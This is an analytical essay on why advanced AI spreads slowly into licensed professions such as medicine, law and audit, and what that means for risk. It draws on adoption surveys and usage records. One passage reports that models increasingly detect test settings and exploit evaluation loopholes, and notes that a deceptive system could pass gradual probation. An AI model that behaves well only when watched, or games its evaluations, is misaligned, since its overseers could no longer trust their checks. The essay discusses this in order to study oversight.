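# Where advanced AI spreads last, and what slow sectors mean for risk

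## What it means for AI to spread late, and why it may matter for risk

The diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of its use among people, firms and public bodies, and it happens much faster in some fields than in others. Programmers took up AI tools within a few years of their release. In medicine, law, audit and aviation, a qualified human still usually signs off on the most important decisions, and many observers expect these professions to be the last to hand such decisions to AI. The delay could waste much of the technology's benefit. It could also keep people in charge for longer, or let problems build up and emerge when the rules change.

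### From invention to diffusion

Discussions of "AI progress" often conflate several processes. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes four. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT). *Innovation* is building products with those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises. In medicine, for example, researchers might train a model that can read clinical notes, and a software company might build it into a tool that drafts discharge letters. One hospital might then buy the tool, and over the following decade other hospitals might do the same and change their staffing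 and training around it.

Each step needs its own evidence. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, pairs invention with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and products with "uplift" studies (which measure how much a tool improves people's work). Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the later adaptation of whole organisations. Using evidence about one step to judge another causes mistakes. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam. That was evidence about invention, but weak evidence about legal practice, because lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions.

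Adoption usually follows an S-curve over time. It starts slowly because few people have the product, it works badly, and nobody nearby can show how to use it. It speeds up as early users become examples to others, suppliers fix faults, and prices fall. Eventually it levels off, because the people left over either gain little from the product or face some barrier to it. A profession's curve may therefore start late, climb slowly, or level off at a low ceiling, and these are hard to tell apart from inside the profession. A sector that has sat at 3 per cent for years may be about to climb steeply or may stay there for good. How widespread AI appears also depends on whether one counts users or hours of use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

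### What makes a profession regulated

A regulated profession is an occupation that only licensed people may practise. A state or professional board grants the licence, normally after training and examination, and can suspend or revoke it. The law reserves certain acts for licence-holders. These vary by country but typically include prescribing medicines, representing a client in court, signing the audit opinion on a company's accounts, and releasing an aircraft to service after repair. Much of the work around these acts needs no licence. For example, a clerk may prepare the prescription form, and a trainee may draft the pleading.

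The reservation has force because professionals are personally liable for their work. A patient whose doctor prescribes the wrong drug can sue for negligence, and the court will ask whether the doctor met the standard of care, meaning the conduct it expects of a competent member of the profession. The board can also open its own case. The signature on a prescription thus identifies a person who is responsible for the result. Doctors, lawyers and auditors commonly carry insurance against negligence claims, often because the law or an employer requires it, and an insurer that cannot price a new practice may charge more for it or exclude it from the policy.

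An AI system fits badly into this arrangement because it holds no licence, a board cannot strike it off, and it has no assets to pay damages. A hospital that wanted an AI system to perform a reserved act would need a change in the law or an exemption, a settled answer on who pays when the system errs, and an insurer willing to cover that liability. Most software development faces no such hurdles; for example, anyone may write a web page and put it online.

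### Advice and authority

Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe an antibiotic to a patient who already takes a blood thinner. She asks an AI system whether the two drugs interact, reads the answer, perhaps checks it in a reference work, and writes the prescription. This is advisory use, in which AI drafts, summarises or suggests, and a human decides and signs. Arrangements for licensing, liability and insurance don't change, no regulator needs to act, and the hospital may not know that she used AI.

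Suppose another patient's blood-pressure tablets are running out. An AI system reads the record, asks the patient about side effects, and sends the renewal to the pharmacy without a doctor looking at the case. This is delegated authority. The medical question may well be easier than the one about the antibiotic, and the same model might answer both. But no human approves the individual case, so nobody is in place to catch an error before the patient takes the tablets, and somebody has to settle who is responsible. A fault in the renewal system can also recur in every similar case until someone notices the pattern, whereas a doctor's mistake usually harms one patient.

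Many uses fall in between. A doctor who clears two hundred AI-prepared renewals in ten minutes has approved each one on paper, but it is doubtful that she has overseen any of them. Official counts also miss informal use, which neither the employer nor the regulator has approved. Saying that medicine "has adopted AI" or "resists AI" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies the kind of use.

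### The argument of *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They expect the same of AI, with the slowest progress in tasks where errors have serious consequences. Their main evidence is a list of about fifty uses of what they call predictive optimisation, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict how individuals will behave and makes decisions about them based on those predictions. The list includes predictions of criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. They found that most of these systems use decades-old statistical techniques such as regression, with a fairly small set of hand-picked variables. They found none that used transformers, the design behind current language models.

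AI spreads slowly in high-risk fields partly because complex models fail in ways that developers do not foresee in testing, as a hospital tool for predicting sepsis did. Regulators respond by demanding evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Products also improve through use, and where a mistake can kill, each round of use has to stay small until the previous round has proved safe. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while a comparable loop of practice and correction took over two decades for self-driving cars. Organisations also delay adoption, even where safety is not at stake. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, and the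 gains came only once factory owners had redesigned their plants around production lines.

The two authors draw conclusions about risk from this. Their September 2025 guide, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, restates their core thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not from development alone. People can therefore intervene at many points between the laboratory and the clinic.

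Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to prevent accidents, and regulation to fill the gaps. For example, Cruise, a self-driving company that expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse outside the model, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters and browser protections can catch the fraud later. Their argument about misalignment, in which a system acts against the intent of its developer or user, relies most on slow adoption. They expect that a system would have to perform reliably on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. People would stop using a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them from the shop as quickly as possible.

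Deception is the weak point in that last argument, since a system that behaves well only because it detects a test would pass the same probation. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an important but manageable engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and build several layers of defence around it. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If so, gradual promotion to more serious work gives less assurance than it would with a human trainee.

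The essay leaves military AI out of its analysis. It also acknowledges that safety regulation would be harder if AI were adopted too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. In April 2025 it reported no examples of such rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way, and it named the adoption rate of new applications as a key thing to watch.

### What slow hospitals leave out

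The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass human ability. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, accuses them of focusing on the most cautious institutions when the most aggressive adopters set the pace. While hospital committees deliberated over sepsis software, doctors began typing treatment plans into ChatGPT on their own initiative; the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. The group also argues that hospitals are the wrong place to look, because the adopters that matter most in its scenario are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. An AI company needs no professional licence to let its own models write its code and run its experiments. If that work produced a sudden gain in capability, the most dangerous systems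 could exist before pharmacies had permission to automate refills.

The two sides disagree less about doctors than they seem to. A doctor who consults a chatbot uses it for advice, often informally. An institution had to buy, install and publicly defend the systems on Narayanan and Kapoor's list before it could use them to make decisions about people. Chatbots can spread fast while these institutional systems spread slowly. The point about AI companies is more fundamental because it concerns where the hazard arises, and medical licensing, however strict, does not slow AI developers.

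*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay by another critic, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion but denies that this makes the technology normal. Slow adoption is evidence about institutions, and it leaves open what the technology can do and what the world will look like in fifty years. The essay's most concrete example of a catastrophe is biological. A person who wants help engineering a pathogen needs access to a capable model, but doesn't need any institution to adopt it.

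Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, since they never rested the whole safety case on slow diffusion. Their guide in AI as Normal Technology separates an economic argument, that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion, from a safety argument, that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment (the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend). They write that a reader may coherently accept one and reject the other. This separation is important for the study of late sectors because, even if AI's slow spread in medicine were beyond dispute, the risk of losing control of the most capable systems could remain almost unchanged.

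In November 2025, members of both camps published their points of agreement in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They expected diffusion to stay fairly gradual until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that if companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade, things would not be normal at all. They also agreed that nobody should give current AI autonomous control over critical systems. They still disagreed about how near strong AGI might be and whether a laboratory could produce it without long practice in the real world.

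### The authors' position in 2026

The original essay presented its argument as valid even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. Narayanan (2026) made a narrower claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers. He argued that the framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity intervenes, and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

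Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) went further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. They place views of AI on a chart with two axes: how seriously a person takes the technology's power to transform society, and how seriously that person takes the bottlenecks between capability and effect. Technological determinists take only the power seriously. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. Defenders of the status quo take only the bottlenecks seriously and treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and think few others do. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects.

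Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their worked example. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics that trials are the bottleneck, then ask what would ease it, such as testing more drugs in computer simulation or having different regulatory institutions. They accept that delay can provide valuable time but object to delay as an end in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also want to measure recursive self-improvement by giving AI agents open-ended research projects. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that the first agents produced.

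The disagreement is therefore now about whether a jump in capability could remove the bottlenecks that make hospitals slow. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the opposing expectation, that superintelligence would transform the world very shortly after arriving, whereas electricity took decades. Evidence from clinics and law firms cannot settle which forecast is right, but it can settle some narrower questions about how late sectors affect the economy and the people who are supposed to be in charge.

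### Three hypotheses about late sectors

One economic hypothesis is that sectors slow to adopt AI hold back the whole economy. If people cannot do without medical care, legal certainty or air transport, and cannot replace them with something cheaper, these services become weak links that limit total output however productive everything else becomes. AI as Normal Technology reports that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost, which is the kind of case that would support the hypothesis. It would count against the hypothesis if the whole economy grew rapidly while the licensed professions carried on as before, or if customers bypassed those professions, for instance by taking a legal question to a chatbot.

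The hypothesis matters for risk mostly indirectly. Slower growth might give governments more time to deal with accidents and misuse. Workers whose tasks remain indispensable also keep some bargaining power, which works against a gradual loss of human influence. But expensive delays create pressure to drop safeguards. The hypothesis is relevant to loss of control only where a slow sector supplies something that AI developers need, which medicine and law mostly do not.

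A more hopeful hypothesis is that slow sectors preserve human oversight. This is true only if professionals who must sign off on AI output notice and correct errors more often than anyone would without the requirement. Trials can test that. The hypothesis fails if doctors approve wrong answers about as readily as right ones, or lose the ability to do the task unaided, even if they sign every form. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect little from a rule that a human approve each AI action. They think that in most settings, either the human ends up approving actions without real scrutiny, or whoever follows the rule loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic fail-safes.

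Oversight affects more kinds of risk than growth does. Working checks prevent accidents and some misuse, as when a doctor refuses a suspicious request for opioids. They also reduce the risk of loss of control, but only in the areas they cover. An AI system without the power to prescribe cannot abuse that power, though it may have other powers elsewhere. Oversight is most closely connected to the gradual loss of human influence, in which people hand over decisions one at a time until they can no longer take them back. Competent professionals with real authority are an obstacle to this process. Bengio and colleagues list risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI, separately from loss of control, which they class as a malfunction.

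Slow sectors may also adopt late and abruptly, before their institutions are ready. A ban, a missing payment rule or unclear liability could keep authorised use near zero for years while the technology improved and informal use grew. Once the obstacle was removed, use would rise sharply. Small drones are a possible precedent. They spread rapidly in the United States after the Federal Aviation Administration settled the rules in 2016, though Narayanan and Kapoor cite the case to praise clear regulation. Adoption would be late but not abrupt if regulators widened the permitted uses step by step and delegated authority rose smoothly with them. The claim that institutions would be unprepared would fail if late adopters had few accidents, which is quite possible, since they get a better-tested product and can learn from other people's mistakes.

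Accidents are the most obvious danger of a sudden switch. Fraudsters may also find the new automated channels before anyone has secured them. The risk of losing control could grow too, because AI systems would gain authority in many places at once, when they were more capable than today. A hidden fault or a deceptive system would then have greater reach. If the staff who used to do the work left quickly, the change would be hard to reverse, which would further erode human influence.

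All three hypotheses can be true of the same profession. Medicine could slow the economy through the 2030s while doctors carefully check AI output, and then routine prescribing could pass to AI within two years of a change in payment rules. The delay might make the switch abrupt, because governments under pressure to cut waiting lists are unlikely to phase in a reform gradually. Oversight could also weaken earlier, without anyone noticing, if doctors came to depend on AI advice long before the law gave AI any authority. The date of the legal handover would then be a poor guide to when doctors had stopped making the decisions.

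## Surveys and usage records: where AI is used least

In the newest official American and British surveys, the businesses least likely to use AI are mostly builders, hauliers and shops, rather than medical, law or audit firms. American health care is slightly above the average for all businesses, and finance, one of the most heavily regulated industries, is near the top. But the order changes when researchers count workers instead of businesses, and again when they count tasks. Most of these counts also don't separate clinics that draft letters with a chatbot from those that let software renew prescriptions.

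### The Census Bureau's changing question

The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six panels, each surveyed once every twelve weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses, around 10 per cent, responded when the Bureau added extra questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026. That many responses keeps random error small for national estimates, but the estimates could still be biased if the businesses that reply differ from those that don't.

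Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in early August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). A dental practice that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no, because advertising is not part of the service it provides. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions". The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, puts the national rate under this wider question at 17.3 per cent. Much of the apparent jump that autumn therefore came from the change in wording.

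The new question also changed the measured gap between sectors. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the two versions for five large industries. Reported AI use rose by 10.6 percentage points, to about 33 per cent, in professional services, which range from law firms to software consultancies. It rose by only 7.5 points in manufacturing, but that more than doubled the rate there. By these figures, professional firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

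The Bureau reworded the question again in October 2026, starting with the survey that covered October 5 to 18. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation by a consultancy that sells AI services to health care providers, breaks the series at that point. In the last survey before the change, 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses reported using AI, compared with 24.6 per cent of all businesses. In the next survey, the figures were 24.6 and 24.2 per cent. The new question may explain some of the sector's drop, but results for a single sector can also change sharply between surveys with the same wording. Health care's rate fell from 21.6 to 18.6 per cent in early February 2026, then rose to 21.8 per cent two weeks later.

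### Builders, hauliers and shops

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the national rate of AI use at 19.8 per cent for the survey ending May 3, 2026. The rate was 39.7 per cent in the information sector, which includes publishers, broadcasters and software companies, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and about 14 per cent in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* ranks sectors nationally by their answers to extra survey questions from the previous winter. Agriculture, transport and construction are near the bottom, and manufacturing is in the lower half. The Bureau leaves farms out of the survey, so "agriculture" here means businesses such as forestry and crop services.

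Health care ranks near the middle, but its average covers very different workplaces. Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. The sector's lead over the national rate has also shrunk. It was 2.9 points in the twelve weeks to January 2026 and 1.8 points in the twelve weeks to early October. In the survey ending November 1 it was 0.3 points, which is too small to be meaningful. The safest conclusion is that American health businesses are about as likely as other businesses to use AI at all.

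The order is similar among British businesses. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12 per cent in late 2023. The rate was 58 per cent in information and communication and 13 per cent in construction. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found the same pattern among large listed American companies, scoring each from 1 to 5 on how deeply it had built AI into its operations. Software, semiconductor and hardware companies were the only groups in which more than half of firms scored 4 or 5. Retailers and transport companies adopted AI more slowly.

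The British government also runs its own survey, and published the second round in October 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April, and longer conversations with 50 of them. The first round, in early 2025, found that 16 per cent of businesses used AI and 80 per cent had no plans to, according to Technopolis Group, one of the two firms that carried it out. ONS cites that earlier round's finding that businesses most often adopted AI to become more efficient and productive. The new round's seven case studies include a hotel, a coach company and an arts organisation, but no medical practice, law firm or auditor.

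Licensing has little to do with the low rates of AI use in construction or retail. American businesses with no plans to adopt AI most often told the Census Bureau that it was "not applicable" to them, and their next most common reason was not knowing what it could do. The OECD's *How do different sectors engage with AI* (2025) makes a similar point about construction, where software might help plan shifts but is unlikely to help pour concrete. Sectors like these may adopt AI late while it mostly handles text and images, but cheaper robots could speed up adoption without any change in the law.

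### Counting firms, jobs and people

A sector's rank also depends on whether a survey counts every firm equally or weights firms by their number of employees. The Census Bureau's headline rate counts them equally. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but provide only 27 per cent of jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up less than 1 per cent and provide 56 per cent of jobs. Large firms use AI more, so weighting by employees raises the national rate for the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 per cent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate is 50 to 60 per cent without the weighting and 60 to 70 per cent with it.

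The 32 per cent is the share of employees whose firm uses AI somewhere, and most of them may never use it themselves. Employees may also use AI when their firm has not adopted it. In the same Census data, 23 per cent of firms said that their workers used AI for work tasks, against the 18 per cent that used it in a business function. Some of that difference is informal use. ONS found a wider gap in Britain, where 55 per cent of employed people said they used AI for work or education.

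Allen compares three American surveys from late 2025 that seem to contradict one another. The Census Bureau found 18 per cent of firms using AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms employing 78 per cent of the workforce had adopted some kind of AI. Allen thinks most of the spread comes from whether the surveys counted firms or workers and whom they sampled, and that question wording and executives' reluctance to seem behind the times explain a smaller share. The 41 per cent is the best estimate of how many people use AI at work, while the 78 per cent is an upper limit on how many could have access to it there.

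None of the three figures is evidence of heavy use. In the worker survey, only 12 per cent of workers had used generative AI every day of the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that the share of American workers using generative AI has kept rising since the surveys began, from 33 to 45 per cent.

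Payment records do not depend on anyone's memory, but the payers are an unusual group. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. This matches an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, which *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts at 55.9 per cent for that month. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, all from Ramp's own transaction data, so "all businesses" is too broad. It also misses the use of free tools, such as a solicitor pasting a contract into a free chatbot, and counts a firm as an adopter even if it pays only for one forgotten subscription.

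### Why health care is both above and below average

In March 2026 the Census Bureau asked 6,277 employed adults about AI in a separate household survey. About one in three health care workers had used AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41 per cent of workers in other occupations (EconoTimes, *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers*, 2026). The gap widened to 12.2 percentage points after statisticians adjusted for age, education, household income and type of employment. Yet in the business survey ending March 22, the rate for health care was 20.5 per cent, above the national rate of 19.1 per cent. Both surveys were taken in the same month, so the difference must come from who was counted and how.

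Suppose ten doctors' offices have ten staff each. In three of them, the manager uses a chatbot to answer online reviews, and nobody else in any of the offices uses AI. That means 30 per cent of the offices use AI, but only 3 per cent of the staff do. AI use in the sector would therefore look much higher in the business survey than in the household survey, although both would be accurate.

The comparison groups differ too. The national business rate includes many small builders and shops, so doctors' offices can exceed it with little AI use. The household survey compares nurses and care assistants with all other workers, including office staff at banks and consultancies. It also groups workers by occupation, not employer. A hospital's accountant or programmer counts as part of the health sector in the business survey but falls under "other occupations" in the household survey, so the household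 figure for health care leaves out some of the people most likely to use AI.

The results by activity are hard to explain if licensing is the main cause. Health workers used AI less than people in other jobs for administrative tasks (17.4 per cent against 29.9) and much less for generating ideas (19.6 against 36), and neither activity needs a licence. Of the eleven activities, they used it more only for "medical care". The questionnaire did not define that term, so some people in other jobs may have been thinking of their own symptoms. The administrative gap may simply reflect that nurses and care assistants spend less of the day at a computer, though hospital rules about patient data could also explain it. The survey tested neither explanation, and its response rate was 10.4 per cent, so its exact percentages deserve little weight.

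### Doctors, lawyers and auditors

Doctors report far more AI use than health workers in general. The American Medical Association (AMA) found that 81 per cent of American doctors used AI in their practices in early 2026, up from 38 per cent in 2023. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* describes this as professional use, with an average of 2.3 uses per doctor. The questionnaire also covered awareness of AI tools and familiarity with their uses, but the 81 per cent counts only doctors who use AI. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* gives the sample as 1,692 doctors, who took part voluntarily.

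TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reports the same survey but puts use at 72 per cent of 2,051 respondents. The larger sample may include people in training, since the article gives separate results for medical students and residents. If about 30 per cent of the extra 359 respondents used AI, the average would fall from 81 to 72 per cent, and that rate is plausible for students who have no practice of their own. This explanation is inferred from the figures and does not come from the AMA. By either figure, use has roughly doubled in three years.

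Each individual use is much less common than the AMA's headline figure of 81 per cent. The most common was summarising medical research and standards of care, which 39 per cent of respondents did with AI. Thirty per cent used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28 per cent used it for billing codes and visit notes. These uses are all advisory, because a doctor reads the summary or signs the note. The 81 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that doctors have not been slow to use AI for advice, but it gives no reason to think that any of them lets AI make prescribing decisions.

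The official statistics are too coarse to show how much lawyers and auditors use AI. Allen points out that the data group lawyers and accountants with consultants, advertising agencies, engineers and computer services firms, so these professions can't be compared. The group ranks near the top, with 33 per cent of firms and 62 per cent of workers using AI at the end of 2025, but heavy use among programmers could easily hide low use among auditors. Figures from companies that sell legal or accounting software are a poor substitute, because the seller benefits from a high number and may have sampled its own customers. There is therefore little independent survey evidence for or against the common belief that audit will be among the last professions to adopt AI.

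### Tasks in Claude's records

In 2026 Anthropic produced a measure called observed exposure by combining records of what people ask its AI model, Claude, to do with two other sources. One is O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. The other is a set of 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which give each task a score called β. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

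A task counts as covered if β is above zero and if Claude's records contain enough work-related use of it. Fully automated use then receives full weight, and use that assists a person receives half. In simplified form, the exposure of an occupation is

E = Σ sᵢ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of working time spent on task i, and wᵢ is 1 for an automated task, ½ for an assisted one and 0 for a task that is not covered. Imagine a lawyer who spends 40 per cent of her time drafting with Claude's help, 10 per cent on document sorting that now runs automatically, and the rest in court or with clients. Her occupation would score 0.4 × ½ + 0.1 × 1, or 30 per cent. A score of 30 per cent could equally describe a job in which AI assists with 60 per cent of the work and automates nothing.

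*How AI will reshape work*, a Euronews article by Yanatma, lists Anthropic's results for broad groups of occupations. In legal work, language models could speed up 89 per cent of tasks, but observed exposure is 20.4 per cent. That is about 23 per cent of what is feasible, compared with 30 per cent in business and finance, 43 per cent in sales and only 5 per cent in architecture and engineering. These figures are less precise than the decimals suggest, because the article gives 35.8 per cent for computer and mathematical occupations, while Anthropic's own text gives 33.

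Among healthcare practitioners, the feasible share is only 59.9 per cent, since much of their work is physical. Medical record specialists have an observed exposure of 66.7 per cent, among the highest of any occupation. Both groups work in the same hospitals, under the same privacy rules and often on the same software. They differ in how much of their work is handling text and in whether it includes acts that the law reserves for licence-holders. The exposure figures cannot separate these two causes.

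Eloundou and colleagues gave the task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" the top score for feasibility. Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed it up, but has not observed Claude performing it. The company suggests several reasons why feasible tasks may be missing from its records, including legal constraints, the need for particular software and steps that a human must verify. For refills, the legal constraint is a plausible explanation, because the law allows only certain professionals to authorise them. But a pharmacy system running on another company's model would not appear in Anthropic's data, and Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions.

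A more general weakness of conversation records is that the software sorting them can detect that someone is editing a document but usually not that the person is a lawyer, so it files the work under a generic task. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared task counts from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot with a survey. The survey asked workers for their detailed occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which ones generative AI had helped with. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were classed as editing written material, although that task belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 per cent of workers.

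Bick and colleagues conclude that measures of AI use by occupation that are built from usage records, including Anthropic's, are probably inaccurate. One of their examples is legal drafting, where editing is only part of the work, so the error could make lawyers' use of AI look lower than it is. The same doubt applies to the Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation*, which adjusts usage records for the size of each workforce and finds little AI use in health care.

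In the worker survey, use was lowest in personal service occupations and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Some of these tasks concern care or safety, and Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may limit use there. They do not test this, and a chatbot is of little use to a caregiver lifting a patient, regardless of liability. Their other findings fit an explanation based on workplace rules a little better. Clerical workers used AI less than the feasibility ratings predict, possibly because of compliance and privacy barriers as well as modest technical skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy used it more than predicted. In most occupations fewer than half of workers used AI, so people with the same job and legal duties often differ in whether they use it.

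### Digital readiness as a rival explanation

Finance has strict regulators and is among the heaviest users of AI, while retail needs few licences and is among the lightest, so regulation alone cannot explain the difference. Digital readiness may be another factor. A bank can add AI cheaply because it already has digital records, technical staff and computing power rented from cloud providers, while a care home with paper charts cannot. If licensed sectors also tend to have old computer systems, people may blame licensing for delays that those systems caused.

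Several studies support part of this. Across 35 European countries, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that digital intensity was a basic condition for workers in suitable jobs to take up AI. Beyond that, training and the amount of abstract work in a country's jobs best predicted how readily they did so. In Britain, *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?* (2023) found that firms using cloud services were about 3 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms. That effect is modest, and the whole statistical model, which also included big data use, explained only 16 per cent of the variation between firms. Even a strong link between national or sector averages would not show that cloud software determines whether a particular hospital uses AI, because averages hide most of the differences between organisations.

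Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared digital readiness with legal worries more directly. They used a survey in which firms named the obstacles to adopting AI, covering 24 industries in 15 European Union countries from 2021 to 2025. One group of obstacles was a mismatch between AI and the firm: missing data, lack of expertise, incompatible systems, or no obvious use. Another combined legal uncertainty with ethical, privacy and security concerns. Both were associated with lower adoption, but over the period the association grew stronger for mismatch and weaker for legal and ethical concerns. British businesses surveyed by ONS in 2026 similarly cited lack of expertise and cost more often than regulation, and 41 per cent of those with ten or more employees reported no barrier.

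In the European study, Cette and colleagues found less AI adoption where rules restricted competition among suppliers, burdened digital markets, or made it hard to dismiss staff in industries with high turnover. They did not measure whether the law reserves an industry's own tasks for licensed people. Their method removes each industry's fixed characteristics before comparing industries, so it would remove the effect of any licensing rule that stayed the same throughout 2021–2025. They also caution that firms may discover their skill shortages only after they start using AI, in which case adoption would lead firms to report shortages.

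*Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (2024) tested the effect of regulation directly, but it measured which companies appoint an executive to lead on AI, which is a distant proxy for use. Larger companies, technology companies and those that already had a chief data or digital officer were more likely to appoint one. Being in a regulated industry made no significant difference once size and technology were taken into account. But licensing boards don't control these appointments, and a bank might create the post because its regulators ask hard questions. The OECD found that digital and AI intensity do not always go together across sectors, which is an objection to the digital explanation.

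Digital readiness probably better explains why some sectors use AI and others don't use it at all. It is weaker at explaining why AI is used for some tasks within a sector and not others. Many clinics already handle refills electronically, so a lack of digital records doesn't convincingly explain why a model that helps write visit notes never authorises a refill. The two explanations may also be connected, since rules on patient data can slow a hospital's move to newer systems. To separate them, researchers would need to compare reserved and unreserved tasks done by the same staff on the same software.

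### Advice, automation and authority

The Census Bureau's extra questions come closest to measuring what AI does once a business has it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66 per cent of firms using AI did so only to assist with tasks that people still performed. Nationally, 10.1 per cent of firms using AI said that it had replaced a task previously done by an employee, according to the NC Department of Commerce, and Bonney and colleagues found that 71 per cent of the firms replacing tasks had replaced only a small number. But these figures don't separate trivial tasks from consequential ones. A shop that no longer pays someone to write product descriptions counts the same as an insurer that lets software reject claims, although only the insurer has delegated a decision that can seriously harm someone.

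In surveys, workers report which of their tasks AI helps with, so the surveys detect advice well but can miss full delegation. If a clinic handed prescription refills entirely to an AI system, its doctors would no longer do that task and would have no AI use to report. Full delegation could then lower the measured rate of adoption. Automated use in Anthropic's records is a better sign of full delegation, but a programmer may automate a process and still have a colleague approve every result.

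| Evidence | What counts as use | What it can establish | What it reveals about delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business survey (U.S. Census Bureau) | Any use in the past two weeks | Which industries have started to use AI | Whether AI replaced tasks, but not who approves the results |
| Worker survey (Bick and colleagues) | AI helped the worker with a task | Which jobs and tasks involve AI | Almost nothing, since fully delegated tasks disappear |
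| Survey of doctors (AMA) | Any professional use | How common advisory use is in one profession | Almost nothing |
| Payment records (Benaich) | A payment during the month | Which customers of one company buy AI | Nothing |
| Usage records (Anthropic) | Work-related use of Claude | Which tasks people give to one company's model | Whether use is automated, but not whether a human signs |

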